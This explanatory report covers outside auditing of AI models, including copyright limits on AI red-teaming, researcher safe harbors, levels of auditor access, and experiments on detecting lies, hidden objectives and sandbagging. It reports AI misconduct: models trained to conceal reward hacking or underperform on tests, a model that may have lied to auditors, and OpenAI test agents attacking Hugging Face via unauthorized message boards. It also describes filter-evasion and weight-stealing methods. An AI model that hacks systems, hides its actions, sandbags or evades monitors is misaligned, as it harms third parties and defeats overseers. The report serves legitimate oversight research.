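National enforcement has barely begun. Germany's law took effect on July 23, 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Manufacturers face extra repair requirements as new legislation takes effect* (2026), while Spain was still preparing its own in late August. Member states must let public authorities, consumer or environmental groups, or professional organizations take manufacturers to court or before a regulator. Only one of the three is required, so a country can choose public authorities alone.

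An older set of EU rules gives some idea of what to expect from them. Since June 2025, makers and importers of smartphones have had to publish repair instructions and spare part prices on a free website, and enter its address in a public EU registry. Opsomer (2026), of iFixit, reports that iFixit and the campaign group Right to Repair Europe checked 2,334 smartphone records in the registry after the first year. Only about 18 percent led readily to the required information. Half had no address, and nearly 5 percent referred buyers to the shopping sites Temu or AliExpress. Some manufacturers with blank entries had still given themselves the top grade for repairability.

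Groups that campaign for stronger repair laws did the check, but anyone can confirm a blank entry by looking it up in the registry. Opsomer blames a lack of staff in the member states, which have to verify compliance. A computer could find the blanks automatically, but checking whether an AI developer had given an auditor complete logs would take far more expertise, and the regulator would have no public registry to start from.

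## Copyright law, terms of service and research without the vendor's consent

The repair laws in Texas and Oregon require manufacturers to provide tools and manuals. Copyright exemptions only let owners access a product's software without the manufacturer's help and without breaking copyright law. A farmer with only an exemption may hack a tractor, but Deere doesn't have to explain what the farmer finds. AI researchers want both kinds of right. A law requiring developers to share material could get them weights and logs, and a legal right to examine models would protect them when they test one without its developer's consent. In 2024 some researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption and were refused.

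### What Section 1201 forbids and what it excuses

Section 1201 bans breaking any digital lock that controls access to a copyrighted work. Copyright covers the software in a tractor, so an owner who bypasses its password or encryption can break the law even if they only want to fix the machine.

Congress wrote some permanent exemptions into the law. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also adopt temporary exemptions recommended by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. According to the final rule from the last review, in the Federal Register (2024), petitioners must show that Section 1201 will more likely than not hamper lawful uses of a particular class of works in the next three years. They therefore have to prove both that the use would be lawful and that Section 1201, rather than something else, prevents it, and the AI researchers failed to prove the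 second point.

An exemption covers only the person who breaks the lock. Section 1201 also prohibits making or selling tools for breaking locks, and the Librarian of Congress cannot grant exemptions from that ban. A farmer may therefore bypass Deere's lock, but a company that sells the farmer a program to do it still risks a lawsuit.

The Librarian of Congress first exempted the repair of cars and tractors in 2015. Deere had objected that buyers license a tractor's software rather than own it. The exemption now covers diagnosing, repairing and modifying cars, boats and farm machines, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026). Other exemptions cover repairs to consumer devices, commercial kitchen equipment and medical devices.

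Security researchers also won an exemption in 2015. A coalition that studied medical devices got permission to look for flaws in them, but only after a 12-month delay, according to the Software Freedom Conservancy. The current exemption covers good-faith research on computer programs in general. Researchers must have acquired the device lawfully or have permission from the computer's owner or operator.

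In 2024 the Librarian of Congress added a DMCA exemption for vehicle operational data over manufacturers' opposition, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule on DMCA Grants Circumvention Exemptions*. Owners and lessees, or people acting for them, may now break a digital lock to read, store and share the data that a car, truck or tractor produces. The exemption helps only while the data is in the vehicle. Taking telematics data from the manufacturer's servers without permission may violate anti-hacking laws, which the Librarian cannot waive.

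Owners also have to keep defending the exemptions they have. The Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions for the period from October 2027 to October 2030, and the Register intends to recommend keeping every existing exemption except the one for medical device repair, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). On September 1, 2026, a federal appeals court held that using copyrighted software to repair medical devices is fair use, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Fair Use Repairs On Med Device Software* reports, but the Office still ordered a full review of the exemption eight weeks later.

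Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, describes the objections that led the Office not to renew the exemption for medical devices. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, submitted sworn statements from executives and argued that service software and manuals are separate works from the software that runs a device, and that manufacturers put them behind different locks and sell them separately. The Office decided that this evidence might make its earlier findings unreliable. Independent repairers must therefore prove their case again, although a court has just rejected a challenge to the exemption.

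### The request to study AI models

Jonathan Weiss started the 2024 request by petitioning for an exemption to get around access controls on generative AI models and study their biases. HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report security flaws, supported the petition. So did the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that promotes legal protection for security research, and a group of academic researchers.

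These supporters wanted a broader exemption than Weiss had proposed. The Hacking Policy Council's *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) records their final position that the exemption should cover research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety". They feared that the existing exemption for security research would not protect someone who tested whether a model discriminated by race, produced sexual images or reproduced other people's work.

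The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright Office about the value of such research. NTIA, which the Register must consult, said it would support an exemption similar to the one for security research, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) lists no AI developers among the opponents of the proposed exemption. The opponents were a trade group for app makers, the organizations that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners. The disc organizations pointed out that televisions and disc players now contain AI, so a loosely worded exemption might let people break the digital locks on films. The copyright owners argued that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break.

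In response, the researchers named three barriers: developers require an account, limit how many prompts a user can send, and use safeguards that block certain prompts and answers. A researcher might get past a safeguard by adding text that keeps the filter from detecting a forbidden request.

The Register accepted much of their case, finding that the research was socially important and probably did not infringe copyright. But the Register recommended against the exemption because the barriers came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change, and because the methods the researchers described probably did not count as breaking a lock under Section 1201.

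The second reason is that someone who tricks a hosted chatbot into answering a forbidden question has changed its output but has not clearly gained access to any copyrighted program. A chatbot is usually several programs. One provides the screen where the user types, others add instructions to the prompt or filter the answer, and another counts the user's prompts. The Register also noted that users might never have access to the model itself, only to software that passes messages to it, and that nobody had settled whether copyright protects AI models.

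Another problem was that the supporters' proposed wording borrowed the security exemption's condition that the owner or operator of the computer must authorize the research. Farmers can usually give that authorization themselves because they own their tractors, but the operator of a hosted model is its developer, and a researcher who has the developer's permission doesn't need an exemption.

The refusal left researchers somewhat better off. Alger (2024), in Security Magazine, reports that the Office had in effect said common AI research techniques did not violate Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns, however, that Section 1201 probably still prohibits breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security, and that other techniques may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking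 law. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that act, but companies can still sue.

The Register was probably right that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' main problem. At the hearing, the copyright owners' representative said that "the Office can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations". Still, an exemption would have removed one legal threat for certain. Without one, a court could disagree with the Register about what Section 1201 covers.

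The Register invited AI researchers to try again in the next review if they could show that Section 1201 was harming their work. Petitions for that review were due on August 24, 2026, and the Office has grouped the new and contested requests into ten classes. Gayed's account mentions captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, but not AI research, though it doesn't list all ten classes. If nobody petitioned for an AI research class, an exemption could not take effect until 2030.

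Academics already have more freedom to collect training data than to test the models companies build from it. The Copyright Office confirmed in October 2026 that an existing exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities break digital locks on copyrighted works to compile AI training data.

### Account terms in place of a lock

A farmer who hacks a tractor has physical possession of it. Deere has to discover the hack and then sue to stop it, and the farmer can keep working in the meantime. An AI model runs on its developer's servers, so the developer can end a researcher's access to the model by closing their account, without going to court.

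Suppose a researcher wants to measure how often a chatbot will help someone commit fraud. The study requires thousands of prompts, including many that request help with a crime and some designed to bypass the filters. The terms of service may prohibit all of this, and the developer's monitoring software can't easily distinguish the researcher from a fraudster because both send the same prompts. The academic researchers told the Copyright Office that people who depend on their accounts for other AI research may avoid such studies.

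Some developers have closed researchers' accounts. The film artist Reid Southen found that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from well-known films. Midjourney banned Southen and then closed a new account that Southen opened, according to Marcus and Southen's *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024).

As a result, outside researchers have concentrated on models they can download. Longpre and colleagues made this point in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the academic researchers cited to the Copyright Office. Meta, for example, had published the weights of Llama 2, so anyone could test it on their own computer without needing an account that could be suspended. The most widely used proprietary models may therefore get less independent testing than models that fewer people use.

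Companies may still persuade a court that Section 1201 also protects their limits on automated use. Google sued SerpApi, which automatically collects Google's search results and sells access to them, under Section 1201. A judge dismissed the suit in July 2026 but allowed Google to refile it, as Masnick (2026) reports in Techdirt. If Google or another company wins a case like this, an AI developer could try the same argument against a researcher who evades its limits on prompts.

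### Safe harbors and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Several promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security flaws, such as a way into another user's account. Those promises did not reliably protect people who studied a model's behavior, and a promise not to sue does not stop a company from closing an account. Some companies also ran access programs for researchers, but the companies chose the participants.

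The paper therefore proposed two safe harbors. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for disclosing flaws, and it would not have sole discretion over what counted as good faith. Under the technical one, it would promise not to suspend accounts for such research. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance, or the company could set up a proper appeals process for suspended accounts.

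Developers could reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers. Vetting prevents much of this, as it does with locksmiths who need anti-theft codes. An appeals process is fairer to researchers without a university affiliation, but it helps only after an account suspension has interrupted their work. Developers could combine the two by letting vetted researchers keep their accounts during a dispute and giving everyone else an appeal.

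A researcher who finds a flaw also needs somewhere to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system in which researchers would submit a standard report describing the flaw and how to reproduce it. Developers would run programs that accept reports about a broad range of flaws, with a safe harbor for those who submit them. A coordinating body would pass each report to everyone the flaw affects. Software security has had such bodies for decades, and AI arguably has a greater need for one, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on other companies' models too.

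Companies have mostly adopted narrower measures since 2024. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten questions in a biological safety test. It selected the participants and required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement. A bounty like this helps a developer repair its safeguards, but the public may never learn what the participants found.

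The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further. Developers who sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against the independent evaluators to whom they give access under the code. The promise covers both lawsuits and account bans, as Longpre and colleagues had wanted, but it does not protect researchers the developer has not accepted. Evaluators must also meet conditions, such as not deliberately disrupting the service and following the developer's disclosure policy.

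HackerOne, which assessed the 2024 copyright ruling in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, published standard safe harbor terms in January 2026 that any company can adopt for its own AI systems. A company that adopts them authorizes good-faith AI research, agrees not to sue over it and waives the parts of its terms of service that would prohibit it. The terms cover research on a model's behavior as well as its security, which fills the gap the Copyright Office left. Adoption is voluntary, and a company can withdraw the terms.

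### What a safe harbor cannot provide

A safe harbor lets researchers probe a model's outputs without asking the developer first. This is worth having because the developer doesn't choose the researchers or their questions, and it has no contract that lets it edit their findings, as it may have with auditors it invites in. Someone investigating a bank's loan model could submit thousands of paired applications and publish the results even if the bank disliked them.

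But a safe harbor does not oblige a developer to give researchers weights, activations, training data or the logs of other people's conversations, or to let them test a model it uses only internally. When a chatbot refuses a request, researchers may not be able to tell from the output whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if the developer also sells the model without the filter.

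Researchers can occasionally work out some of a model's internals from its outputs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of weights from two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The attack used information that OpenAI's service returned about the probability of each possible word, and OpenAI and Google changed their services after hearing about it. A developer that can restrict such information whenever it likes controls how much outsiders learn this way. It would also have good reason not to let any safe harbor it offered cover attempts to copy weights.

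Farmers' experience suggests that legal permission to examine a product is not enough, even for people who possess it. Farmers have been allowed to break the locks on their tractors since the exemption took effect, but in 2025 the FTC and the states still listed thousands of trouble codes that farmers could not resolve without a dealer. Few farmers can reverse engineer a control unit, and Section 1201 prevents companies from selling them a tool to do it. They needed Deere's own tool, which the exemption did not require Deere to supply.

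AI researchers who want weights or logs are in a worse position, because they have no copy to break into. The closest parallel in copyright law may be the exemption for text and data mining, which lets universities bypass digital locks to build collections of books and films for research. In 2024 the Register of Copyrights recommended letting researchers from other universities log in to a collection over a secure connection for their own projects, but not letting them have a copy. An auditor could study a model's weights on the same terms. But the university is willing to open its collection, and if an AI developer is unwilling to give access, the auditor needs a law or a court order that compels it.

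## What each level of model access lets an auditor find

A law or court order that opens an AI model to auditors has to specify how much access they get. Researchers have argued for years over what an auditor gains at each level, from outputs to word probabilities, activations, weights, and then documents about the model. In November 2026, one group measured some of these gains and found that they depend heavily on what the auditor wants to know.

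### Why outputs may not be enough

Casper and colleagues argued against relying on black-box access in January 2024, when, as far as the public knew, leading developers gave outside auditors little else. An auditor who sees only outputs can prove that a model has a fault by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot prove that no such input exists, because there are far too many to try. The auditor therefore has to guess which inputs matter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanations of its own answers are often unreliable too.

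Black-box tests have an advantage over deeper ones because they show how a system behaves, while an auditor who reads its internals has to infer how it would behave. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* gives this as one reason to treat black-box access as the minimum for any audit. The same test also works on any model and exposes fewer of the developer's secrets. The paper leaves open which audits need more access. More recently, *Position* (2026) argues that tests of behavior cannot verify the safety claims that AI governance now demands.

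### What each step adds

At the next level of access after outputs, an auditor also sees the probability the model gave to each possible word, or the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a dangerous "yes" to some question once in 500 tries. An auditor who sees only the answers would need 500 queries on average to see it once, while one who sees the probabilities could learn from the first query that "yes" has a 0.2 percent chance. Most replies are longer than one word, so the reduction in queries is usually smaller, but the auditor still learns more from each query.

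Activations and gradients let an auditor search for faults instead of guessing. Gradients show which small changes to an input would push the model toward a forbidden answer, so a program can use them to refine an attack step by step. Casper and colleagues note that researchers developed some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way, by computing them on an open-weight model and then trying them on the proprietary ones. An auditor without access to a model's internals can therefore get some of the same benefit by using a different model.

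Activations may also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by echoing their politics. An auditor could read thousands of conversations and still miss the flattery. But if no probe could detect from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model would have no information on which to base the flattery. However, a capable model may well encode a user's politics without acting on them, so a successful probe would not show whether the model flatters users.

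An auditor with access to the weights can run the model freely and train it further. Training on a few examples can restore abilities that the developer tried to suppress, so an auditor can use it to find out what a thief or a customer with training access could do with the model. De facto white-box access, in which the auditor works through an interface without a copy of the weights, also allows all of these tests. The interface needs careful design, since some combinations of internal signals would let someone reconstruct the weights.

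Material outside the model itself, such as training data, internal test results and details of the developer's methods, helps an auditor find the cause of a fault and choose what to test. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that earlier checks had missed. An auditor who has the developer's internal test results can avoid repeating tests, and details of the developer's methods can reveal shortcuts.

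This was a survey of techniques, and much of its evidence came from image classifiers and older language models. It showed that deeper access makes more tests possible, but not how much more an auditor would find.

### Three audits, measured

Goyal and colleagues addressed that question by running the same audits with different resources. For each audit, they trained a probe to answer the auditor's question from whatever the auditor could see. They varied how far into the model the probe had access, how many queries the auditor could make, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) the probe had, as a stand-in for the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

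**Fairness.** One audit estimated the average difference in how a model treats two groups. If a bank's model approves 62 percent of applicants from one group and 50 percent from the other, the gap is 0.12. An auditor who estimates 0.15 is off by 0.03, and the mean absolute error is the average size of such errors. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers to have gaps of different sizes. Each classifier made a yes-or-no decision from five inputs. The auditor had 4 to 100 queries for each estimate and a probe with 500 to 200,000 parameters.

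Looking further into the classifiers reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probes had 10,000 parameters or more. The small benefit of looking further makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. But outputs may not answer every question about fairness because, as Casper and colleagues point out, a model can pass a simple statistical test and still reason in a biased way.

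**Manipulated answers.** The fairness result also assumes that the auditor receives the model's real answers. A bank that wants to hide its model's decision on the auditor's loan application could return the decision on someone else's application instead. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with another 1,500 small classifiers. They chose substitutes that received the opposite decision with about the same confidence and otherwise resembled the original as closely as possible. The auditor had 1 to 1,400 queries per model and a probe of 500 to 100,000 parameters.

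The score here was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect probe scores 1.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe. Access to the logit raised the average score by 0.08, and access to the hidden layer (an intermediate stage of the computation) nearest the output raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it retained details of the application that later layers had lost. The final average was only about 0.7, but it includes auditors with a single query, who did little better than chance. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and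 larger probes rarely helped.

The value of access also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In a side experiment, the researchers substituted the most similar application with the opposite decision, without matching for confidence. The model was usually almost undecided about these substitutes, so an auditor could detect them almost perfectly from the logit alone.

Outputs are therefore enough to measure a fairness gap only if the auditor can trust them. An auditor might avoid this problem by testing through an ordinary customer account, so the developer doesn't know which answers to falsify, but that won't work for a model the developer uses only internally. A dishonest developer could also fake the activations. Goyal and colleagues argue that many layers of activations are harder to fake than one answer, but their simulated developer always passed on real activations from the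 substitute application.

**Lies.** The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The models were told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then judged simple statements true or false, such as whether Bishkek is a city. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. It had about 1,200 to 30,000 parameters and was trained on 100 to 3,000 transcripts.

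Access mattered most here too, but nearly all of the benefit came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which raised AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each deeper layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. With a small probe and 3,000 transcripts, the reply text alone gave a score of 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule based on tests of Gemma could give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

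### Trading queries for access

A level curve joins the combinations of resources that produce the same audit score, as a contour line on a map joins points of equal height. The table gives Goyal and colleagues' average lie-detection scores for their largest probe.

| Transcripts | Reply text only | Text and word probabilities | Text, probabilities and one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.924 |
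| 560 | 0.806 | 0.847 | 0.965 |
| 1,800 | 0.850 | 0.891 | 0.978 |
| 3,000 | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.981 |

An auditor who needs a score of about 0.85 can reach it with 1,800 transcripts of the reply text alone, or with 560 if they also have a summary of the word probabilities. In this case, the summary replaces about 1,240 transcripts. A developer that didn't want to release the summary could offer the auditor the extra transcripts instead.

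An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts scores 0.924, and an auditor without the hidden layer doesn't reach that score even with 3,000 transcripts. The dataset may exaggerate this gap. It contains only 482 different statements, so the largest samples mostly added new replies to statements the probe had already been trained on. New statements might have helped more.

The high scores also apply only to the kind of lie the probe was trained on. With all the layers and the most training data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 when the same probes were tested on other kinds of lies. In one of these tests, a user stated a harmful purpose and asked a multiple-choice question about dangerous knowledge, and the model lied by picking a different letter from the one it would normally give. The probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing, and had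 done somewhat better with only the text and word probabilities, at 0.57 and 0.56. Once the probes could see hidden layers, more training data also lowered their scores on new kinds of lies by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

The probes had probably learned signs specific to one kind of lie, and more access and data let them fit those signs too closely. Deeper access still helped detect some new kinds of lie. For example, when models falsely denied knowing an answer, the score for Qwen rose from 0.63 with text alone to 0.87 with all the layers. But an auditor rarely has labeled examples of the lies a model might tell, so 0.67 is a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work in practice.

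### Hidden objectives and hidden abilities

An auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. Researchers study this harder task through auditing games, in which one team hides a fault in a model and other teams try to find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

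This is the most direct evidence that deep access helps, but it comes from one model, and the only team without that access may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams received both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed.

In a later game, auditors misclassified most of the models even though they had access to the internals. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide what they can do, which matters because developers use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform on certain tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to examine them, using prompts, transcripts and probes of the activations, and classified only one correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified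 two correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right on average.

The probes detected deception in one model across many tests, which made them more useful than reading transcripts, but they also falsely flagged harmless models. Training worked better. When the auditors trained the sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, the models performed at their full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had underperformed on purpose.

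An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be doesn't need that proof, and may find permission to train the model more useful than permission to read its activations. The game was small, though, with five models and one team of auditors. The researchers also trained in the underperformance directly, which may make it easier to undo than sandbagging that develops without such training.

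### Fault codes without a code list

An auditor with access to a model's activations sees numbers without their meanings, much as a mechanic with a cheap scan tool sees a carmaker's own trouble codes without their definitions. There are far more activations than trouble codes. Llama 3.3 has 80 layers, and each produces 8,192 numbers for every word or piece of a word, so a reply of 100 such pieces yields more than 65 million numbers.

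Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to list the ideas represented in a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a set of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, from which it can reconstruct the original. Because only a few numbers are nonzero at a time, each one ideally corresponds to a single recognizable idea, called a feature. Researchers can then label a feature, for example "AI regulation", based on which texts activate it.

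A sparse autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in its computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related tool, the transcoder, which imitates a whole section of the model to show how that section turns its input into its output. The review warns that these explanations may fail on data unfamiliar to the model. That is a serious limitation for auditors, who often look for behavior that ordinary inputs don't produce.

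Interpretability tools such as sparse autoencoders have to be trained separately for each model, so a developer could give an auditor every activation and still keep a large advantage by withholding its own autoencoders and the labels for their features. Deere's settlement addresses a comparable problem in tractor repair by requiring the company to share its database of solutions as well as the diagnostic codes. An equal-access rule for AI would also have to cover interpretability tools, or give auditors enough time and computing power to train their own.

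Outsiders already have tools for interpreting the activations of several open-weight models. Goodfire has published sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.3, and Google DeepMind described its own tools, Gemma Scope 2, in a 2025 technical report cited by *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026). For the Qwen 3 models, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used existing transcoders that represent each layer's activations as a list of 163,840 entries. Taylor and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues have each released models in which they planted faults, so auditors can practice finding them.

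### How reliable the tools are

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools on 56 versions of Llama 3.3, each of which they had trained to hide one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favoring Russia's interests. The auditor, an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. It succeeded if any guess was right, which happened in 35.5 percent of runs when it used ordinary chat alone.

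The best tools did not use the model's internals. In the most successful, another AI model wrote varied opening passages and the audited model continued them as plain text instead of answering as a chatbot, which raised the success rate to 58.0 percent. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation reached 53.2 percent, and one that supplied the first words of the model's reply reached 51.6 percent.

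Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models that the researchers had trained more thoroughly not to confess. A tool meant to make models more honest hurt results the most, because the models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

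Sparse autoencoders sometimes helped, but gave little benefit overall. On one group of models that opposed AI regulation, the auditing agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. But it found the behavior in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the models' outputs. In another case, the hidden behavior was cheating on programming tests, and the autoencoder showed features related to programming competitions, but the agent never connected the two.

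Access to internals may still be useful despite these results. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the researchers expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools. However, the tools could be less useful for finding faults that arise in ordinary training. The researchers deliberately trained each behavior into the model, which tends to leave clear traces in the activations, and ordinary faults may look different.

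"Black-box" access here also includes ways of prompting that most customers don't get. A chat window doesn't normally let a user write the start of the model's reply or make the model produce the user's next message. Marks and colleagues had already used two of these techniques in the 2025 game. Anyone with the weights can use such prompts, so the teams with weights may have gained some of their advantage from unusual prompts rather than from reading internals. A developer could allow these prompts without exposing the model's activations.

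### The access levels auditors get

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons. They matched the levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
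| AL1 | Outputs and raw reasoning, including from versions without safety training or filters | Topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Word probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and training on the auditor's own data | Detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
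| AL3 | Activations, gradients, custom training goals and direct access to filters | Breakdown of the training data, and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" because it is unlikely to create significant security risks, and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably handle any that arise. Given the results of the sandbagging game, permission to train the model may be the most valuable part of AL2. Casper and colleagues counted this as white-box access, so if a rule used only the terms "grey-box" and "white-box", an auditor and a developer could disagree about whether it allowed training.

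Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access generally can't replace another. For instance, even an auditor who has all the training data may find it very hard to detect a hidden trigger without access to the model's internals. But they think word probabilities could partly make up for a short audit by giving reliable results from fewer queries. The level curves from Goyal and colleagues support both points, since transcripts could replace word probabilities but not the first hidden layer.

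Also in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, the lowest of its four AI Assurance Levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. The manipulation experiment suggests one reason. To rule out deception, an auditor has to know that the answers and activations come from the real model, and more access alone does not establish that.

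Auditors of proprietary models usually get black-box access, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Some have had access for a week or less, which falls short even of AL1. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice. Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access to a closed model. The published terms of Transluce's pilot at OpenAI don't mention white-box access.

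## How AI developers have limited outside review, and their reasons

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its developer released it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this approach misses problems because a model can cause harm inside the company long before its release, many risks depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and a model may recognize a test and behave differently. Developers expanded access in early 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Since then, the main disputes have been about which questions auditors may ask, whom they may talk to and what they may publish.

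### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behavior: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who worked as a METR contractor. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms they worked under.

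The investigators agreed on the scope with OpenAI on July 29 and started work at its offices that evening. They had planned to stay for two days, but after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August and two more in mid-August, for a total of six. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

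The agreement covered seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the hacking test itself contributed to their behavior

METR had proposed close equivalents of the first six in an earlier post about investigating such incidents. OpenAI asked for the last one.

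OpenAI supplied all the records. For the first two visits, it provided about 285 transcripts, picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, it provided 1,196, including some duplicates, from a simple search for agents that had used the attackers' main message board. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also talked to nine OpenAI researchers. They examined the material on OpenAI's premises and had to ask for anything else because they could not search its systems themselves. They could not query the main model behind the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

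The investigators had two sets of records, so they could check one against the other. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. A developer that wanted to hide the worst transcripts would have had to falsify both records consistently. Other auditors could ask for overlapping records for the same reason, even if they have to rely on the developer to supply them.

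The three investigators had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words), so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had lied. More time, or a capable model from another company, would have reduced this problem. Rules on auditor access therefore need to cover time and tools as well as records.

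OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's published report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR wasn't always sure what the original wording meant, and a reader who has only the paraphrase can't offer a better interpretation. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback.

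### Too narrow, or an excellent precedent

The agreement barred the investigators from assessing several questions that the public would most want answered: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, although it had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and that the break-in to its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but not determine whether OpenAI had dealt with its cause.

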